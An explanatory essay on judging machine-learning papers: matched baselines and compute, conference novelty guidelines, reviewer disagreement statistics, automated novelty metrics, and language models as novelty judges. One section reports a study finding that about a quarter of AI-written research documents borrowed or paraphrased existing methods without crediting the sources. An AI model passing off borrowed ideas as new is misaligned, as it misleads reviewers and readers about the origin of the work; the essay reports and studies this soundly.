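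Some of the steps take few resources, however. Dividing a tuning budget equally between the new method and the baseline doesn't increase the total. Testing a finished model repeatedly takes much less compute than training it again, and Hochlehnert and colleagues ran their tests on rented machines with one graphics chip each. Researchers can also start from baselines that others have tuned, such as those whose settings Wen and colleagues published. In *From 80x to 385x* (2026), a small study of a faster search algorithm, tuning the rival program took about a third of the total effort. This made the rival two to three times as fast, but the new algorithm was still faster. A group that can't afford to train larger models can still publish a fair small test and limit its claim to the sizes it tested.

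The third objection is that some ideas are valuable because they make extra compute usable. If a baseline stops improving with more compute but the new method keeps improving, a comparison at equal, low compute will show no gain. In this case, the third row of the table above, the idea deserves credit for the result even though the result also needed the compute. Similarly, a comparison at equal operations misses the gain from FlashAttention and other ideas that save time but not operations. Researchers can deal with both cases by comparing the methods at several compute budgets, and at equal time as well as equal operations.

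To earn this credit, researchers have to run the baseline with the extra compute and show that it still doesn't benefit after a serious attempt to fix it. In the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, poorly adjusted settings made good optimizers look as if they couldn't scale. The same mistake could make a baseline look unable to benefit from extra compute when it would have with better settings.

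## How novelty in machine learning papers is judged

A matched test can show that a component caused a gain, but not that the component is new. To show that, someone has to identify exactly what the paper claims to have done first and compare it with earlier work.

### What a paper can be first at

A paper can be novel because it proposes a new idea, as Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues did in 2012 with dropout, which keeps any one part of a network from relying too heavily on the others. It can also be the first to combine known parts, as the Transformer paper was.

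Other papers offer a new explanation of a method people already use. In 2015, Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network. They thought it worked by reducing shifts in the distribution of each layer's inputs. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complain that the two never specified how to measure those shifts, and that later researchers repeated the explanation as fact. In 2018, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues added noise that made the shifts worse, and the network still trained well. They proposed instead that batch normalization works by making the loss change more smoothly as the parameters change.

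A new measurement can be valuable without any new method. In 2016 Danqi Chen, Jason Bolton and Christopher Manning examined a popular reading comprehension test built from news articles. According to Lipton and Steinhardt's summary, a single sentence was enough to answer 73% of the questions, and only 2% required several. The rest were ambiguous or contained errors. Simple models also beat the complicated ones that other researchers had designed for the test.

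Finally, a paper can report what a known method does at a new scale, as the GPT-3 paper did.

Different claims to novelty fail for different reasons. If an earlier paper used the same algorithm, the idea is not new, but the later paper can still contribute a new measurement or a result at a new scale.

### What conferences tell reviewers

The main conferences all accept papers that don't introduce a new method. NeurIPS told its 2026 reviewers that originality "does not necessarily require introducing an entirely new method". A new insight from testing existing methods counts as original, and so does a new combination of existing techniques if the authors explain the reasoning behind it. Papers submitted as negative results face a stricter standard, because they must contradict a widely held belief. NeurIPS gives the example of a proof that a linear classifier can't separate classes with a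 curved boundary. Such a proof could be rigorous and important but not original, because readers either know the fact already or would not be surprised by it.

ICML, another of the main conferences, uses much the same wording but also counts applications to real-world problems and theoretical results that need fewer assumptions as forms of originality. Its reviewers give originality a separate score from 1 to 4. ICLR, the third, asks whether a paper contributes new knowledge, and told its 2026 reviewers that a lack of record-breaking results is not in itself a reason to reject a paper.

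ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main conferences on language processing, gives the most specific advice on judging novelty. Reviewers who think they have seen a method before must cite the earlier work, and authors can report reviews that omit the citation. It also warns reviewers against rejecting a paper because its results are unsurprising, it has no precedent, or its method is too simple. Many findings seem obvious only in retrospect, and simple methods are less likely to break and easier to use.

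Conferences also limit how much earlier work authors have to know. ICLR did not require comparisons with papers published in the two months before its deadline, and it excused authors who had missed work available only as a preprint. For ACL Rolling Review, the period is three months. These rules are fair to authors, but they mean that an accepted paper may not be the first to do what it describes.

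Official guidelines are weak evidence of what reviewers do. ACL Rolling Review compiled its warnings from problems at past conferences, so some reviewers evidently reject papers for being simple or unsurprising. In a post about its 2027 conference, ICLR called the judgment of whether a finding is new, unexpected and important "entirely subjective".

### Simple ideas and complicated papers

In *Novelty in Science* (2022), the computer vision researcher Michael Black says he thinks reviewers often mistake complexity, difficulty and technical detail for novelty. He describes a typical review, in which the reviewer objects that a paper changes only one term in the loss and keeps everything else from earlier work. Black replies that if nobody had thought of changing that term, the change is new by definition, and that the insight was to see that a small change could have a large effect.

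Reviewers also call ideas obvious after reading them. Black argues that they should judge an idea as someone who has not yet heard it would. His own early work connected robust statistics, which limits the influence of outliers, with Markov random fields, which can model how neighboring pixels in an image depend on each other. Both were well established, but nobody had combined them. Robust methods are now so common in computer vision that the connection looks obvious.

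The argument works well against demands for complexity, but being first can't be enough. Researchers could change one term in a loss function in countless ways, most of which nobody has tried because nobody expects them to help. Black accepts that a simple idea can be trivial, but suggests it probably isn't if it beats the best existing method. However, a method can appear better just because its developers tuned it more than the baseline, so his defense of simple ideas depends on a fair comparison.

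Lipton and Steinhardt write that advances in machine learning often come from a clever formulation of the problem, better data preparation, careful tuning, or applying an existing method to a new task. Yet authors may emphasize complicated models to satisfy reviewers who prize technical novelty. In Lipton and Steinhardt's account, authors also often propose several changes without ablations when only one of them matters. This makes them seem to have done more work, even though they left out the experiments that would show which change helped. Lipton recalls an experienced colleague telling him, early in his PhD, that a paper needed more equations.

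Melis and colleagues found that a tuned LSTM could beat newer designs. Lipton and Steinhardt, who use this as their main example, think the field might have learned more from the details of the tuning than from the new architectures. They wrote their paper for a workshop debate and present the link to reviewers' preferences as a guess. They support their complaint with examples, including some from their own work, but do not estimate how common the problem is.

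### How often reviewers agree

NeurIPS has twice tested the consistency of its decisions by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 experiment, in which the organizers chose the papers at random and did not tell the committees about the duplication. The committees disagreed about accepting 203 (23.0%) of the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out.

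The acceptance rate puts this figure in context. If two committees accept papers at random with probability p, they disagree with probability

$$2p(1-p)$$

The average acceptance rate for these papers was 22.7%, so committees choosing at random would have disagreed on 35.1% of them. The real committees disagreed about a third less often. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. Agreement was even lower on the papers chosen for special presentations. One committee chose 29 and the other 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Random choice would have put about one paper on both.

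The 2014 experiment had a similar result. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (25.9%) and that each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, but decisions did not become clearly less consistent.

Only estimates exist for later years. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) simulated second committees from nine years of ICLR scores and estimated that they would disagree on 20% to 25% of papers, with no robust trend. The method probably underestimates disagreement. When Huang tested it against the 2021 experiment, it predicted 21.9% with four reviewers per committee, but the actual figure was 26.6% after excluding withdrawn papers.

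None of these figures measures disagreement about novelty alone, because committees also consider correctness, clarity and importance. Cortes and Lawrence came closer to the cause by splitting each score into three parts:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here f is the quality that all reviewers see in paper i, b is how generously reviewer j scores papers in general, and ε is reviewer j's particular opinion of paper i. The variance of f was 1.28 and that of ε was 1.27, so after correcting for generosity, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that the other reviewers did not share. Cortes and Lawrence name novelty as one of the subjective criteria, but their data can't be used to measure how much of the disagreement it causes.

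Beygelzimer and colleagues also asked the senior reviewers of the split papers what had happened. In 48% of the answers, the reviewers said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In some other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as closely related earlier work. A better search would have resolved that kind of disagreement, which isn't a matter of taste.

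Cortes and Lawrence also compared reviewers' scores with later citations. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among 680 rejected papers that they traced to other outlets, higher scores went with more citations. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones. Part of the difference between the two groups may arise because accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

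RoBERTa is a well-known example of a rejected paper that became influential. In 2019 researchers at Facebook and the University of Washington retrained BERT, Google's language model from the year before, with more text, larger batches and longer training. The retrained model matched or beat all the newer designs published as improvements on BERT. ICLR rejected the paper for its 2020 conference, acknowledging in its public decision that the paper gave a better understanding of tuning. But it called most of the findings obvious, on the grounds that careful tuning and more data help, and found the novelty too limited. RoBERTa became one of the most widely used language models of its time. ACL Rolling Review now warns against much the same objection in its guidelines.

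A single case can't show that reviewers are generally biased against new or simple work, since people remember it only because of what happened afterwards. A study of journals by Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues even found that reviewers favored novel manuscripts and did not disagree more about them than about other manuscripts, according to the University of Michigan School of Information. Teplitskiy adds that novel ideas may still do worse at earlier stages, when it is less clear whether they will work.

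### Measures based on citations and text

Researchers have tried to replace these opinions with measurements. Brian Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, looked for unusual pairs in a paper's reference list. For every two journals that a paper cites together, they counted how often other papers cite the same pair, and compared this with the number expected if citations were shuffled at random:

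$$z = \frac{n_{\text{observed}} - n_{\text{expected}}}{\sigma}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation across the shuffles. If a pair appears 5 times when the shuffles average 20 with a standard deviation of 5, z is −3, so the pair is unusual. Among 17.9 million papers, those with mostly conventional pairs but some unusual ones were about twice as likely as average to be highly cited.

The measure works poorly for machine learning. Two distant ideas may both have been published at the same conference, so combining them looks ordinary. It also compares where the cited papers appeared without accounting for how the new paper uses them.

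Other measures use the text of the papers. Arts, Melluso and Veugelers (2023), in *Tracing the Endless Scientific Frontier in Publication Text*, searched 72 million papers for the first appearance of each word and counted how many later papers reused it. For "transistor", the count was 152,036. This method identifies ideas that come with a new name, so it would miss the Transformer, because electrical engineers had used that word for more than a century.

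A more flexible approach turns each paper into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its content. The simplest score is the distance to the nearest earlier paper:

$$s(P) = \min_{Q \in C}\,\bigl(1-\cos(v_P, v_Q)\bigr)$$

where C is the set of earlier papers, v is a paper's embedding, and the cosine is close to 1 when two papers are similar. But similar text does not always mean a similar idea. *NoveltyScope* (2026), which describes a tool for reviewers, points out that papers on the same task may use different methods, while papers with different vocabulary may describe much the same mechanism.

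*An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) tested ten automated novelty metrics by changing the set of earlier papers and checking whether the score moved in the right direction. This method doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of which papers are novel. Adding a copy of the new paper to the earlier work, for example, should lower its novelty score. The best distance measures passed this test almost perfectly, even when the copy was a paraphrase.

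The measures did much worse when Liu and Zhai scattered a paper's claims among several earlier papers. With a quarter of the claims already in earlier work, the nearest-distance score fell for 66% of papers and a related measure fell for 53%, little better than chance. Even a paper built entirely from known parts can seem original if no single earlier paper looks much like it. This is a serious weakness in a field that advances largely by recombining existing ideas.

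### Language models as judges

A language model can read earlier papers and explain how a new one differs from them, which a distance between papers doesn't show. Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond “Not Novel Enough”*, built a system that extracts a submission's content, finds and ranks related papers, and writes an assessment. On 182 submissions to ICLR 2025, the system reached the same conclusion about novelty as the human reviewers in about 75% of cases.

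But agreement with reviewers may not show that a system recognizes novelty. ICLR asked its reviewers for separate novelty ratings in 2022 and 2023. From the papers on which reviewers largely agreed, Liu and Zhai selected the 100 rated highest and the 100 rated lowest for technical novelty, then did the same for empirical novelty. Scores from most of the automated systems barely correlated with these ratings. RAG-Novelty, which uses a language model, did far better, with a correlation of 0.69 for technical novelty.

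But RAG-Novelty succeeded without relying on comparisons with earlier work, apparently by judging general quality from the title and abstract. When Liu and Zhai replaced the related papers it had retrieved with those of another random paper, the correlation stayed at 0.68. The system also failed to detect an exact copy of the paper it was assessing. Judging quality worked because the reviewers' novelty ratings also reflected quality. A high or low rating for technical novelty matched the decision to accept or reject in 93.5% of cases. Among accepted papers alone, the correlation disappeared. Other studies that use reviewers' opinions as the standard may have the same problem.

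Different models also disagree about novelty. *rTaste* (2026), a study of whether AI agents have good research judgment, had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each search the literature and classify the same 415 experiments proposed by AI. Claude labeled 387 of them distinct from existing work, while GPT labeled 298 distinct and most of the rest close variants, so the two agreed on at most 326 experiments, or 79%. The share of ideas judged new in such a study therefore depends heavily on which model checks them.

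*APRES* (2026) found that two runs of the same model were more consistent in their accept-or-reject decisions than the NeurIPS committees. Using a model this way would make decisions less random, but not necessarily better. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would also agree if both chose papers by the number of references. They add that some variation can be useful when judges make mistakes, because it prevents the same kind of paper from being rejected every time.

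### Borrowed ideas in AI-generated research

These weaknesses matter more when AI systems write research papers, because such systems can borrow an idea without copying any text. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to examine 50 research documents written by language models and look for existing work that each one resembled. Earlier studies had asked experts to rate how novel such ideas seemed.

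The experts found that 24% of the AI-generated documents either borrowed significantly from an existing paper or paraphrased its method step by step. The researchers who wrote the original papers helped verify the matches. These documents did not credit their sources, and automated plagiarism detectors were inadequate at catching the borrowing.

With only 12 such cases among 50 documents, the true rate could plausibly be from 14% to 37%. The systems also date from 2024 or early 2025, so current models may borrow more or less. A comparison with human proposals, checked by experts with the same instructions, would be useful because people also reinvent ideas or reuse them without credit. The result still shows how much the instructions matter, since experts can judge from memory whether an idea seems new but have to search when asked for its source.

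Conferences have less and less time for such searches. ICLR says AI tools can now produce papers whose nominal authors can't verify the main claims. For 2027 it limited each author to 20 submissions, with stricter limits for papers on which no author is qualified to review. About 20% of submissions in 2026 had no author qualified to review. Many of those were excellent, so the lack of an experienced author is also a poor test of novelty.

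### Questions to ask about a novelty claim

To judge a paper's novelty, a reader can begin with the nearest earlier work. The paper's list of related work is a good start, but it may leave out preprints and papers from just before the submission deadline. It also helps to search for other names the mechanism may have in other fields. If a paper combines methods, the nearest earlier work may be several papers, one for each part. RoBERTa's nearest earlier work is easy to find because the paper is presented as a study of how to train BERT.

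A paper should state how its method differs from earlier ones, specifically enough for someone to implement the difference. RoBERTa, for example, kept BERT's architecture but used ten times as much text, larger batches and longer training, and it dropped one of BERT's two training tasks. If the stated difference disappears when a reader translates both methods into the same notation, only the terminology is new.

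The difference from earlier work also has to cause the improved result. The RoBERTa paper reports its gains in stages. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT scored 86.6%. Revising the training procedure but keeping the original text raised the score to 89.0%, adding more text raised it to 89.3%, and training for longer raised it to 90.2%. More text therefore added little until the model also trained for longer. But in the first stage the model already processed about three times as many passages as BERT did in training, so part of that gain probably came from more compute.

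The hardest question is whether an expert would have predicted a result, because almost any result looks predictable once it is known. What researchers did beforehand is better evidence than what they say later. Before RoBERTa appeared, several groups had spent months designing replacements for BERT, which they would have had little reason to do if they had known that training BERT properly would work as well. ICLR was right that people expected tuning and data to help, but apparently they didn't expect such a large improvement.

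A paper's novelty also depends on whether experts would have predicted the experiment or its result. *rTaste* tests whether the experiment was predictable by asking reviewers how many of ten researchers would have listed it. A reader can test whether the result was predictable by describing the experiment to a few experts and asking them to forecast the result. If most of them would have run the experiment but their forecasts are far off, the paper's contribution is a measurement, and readers should judge it by the quality of that measurement.
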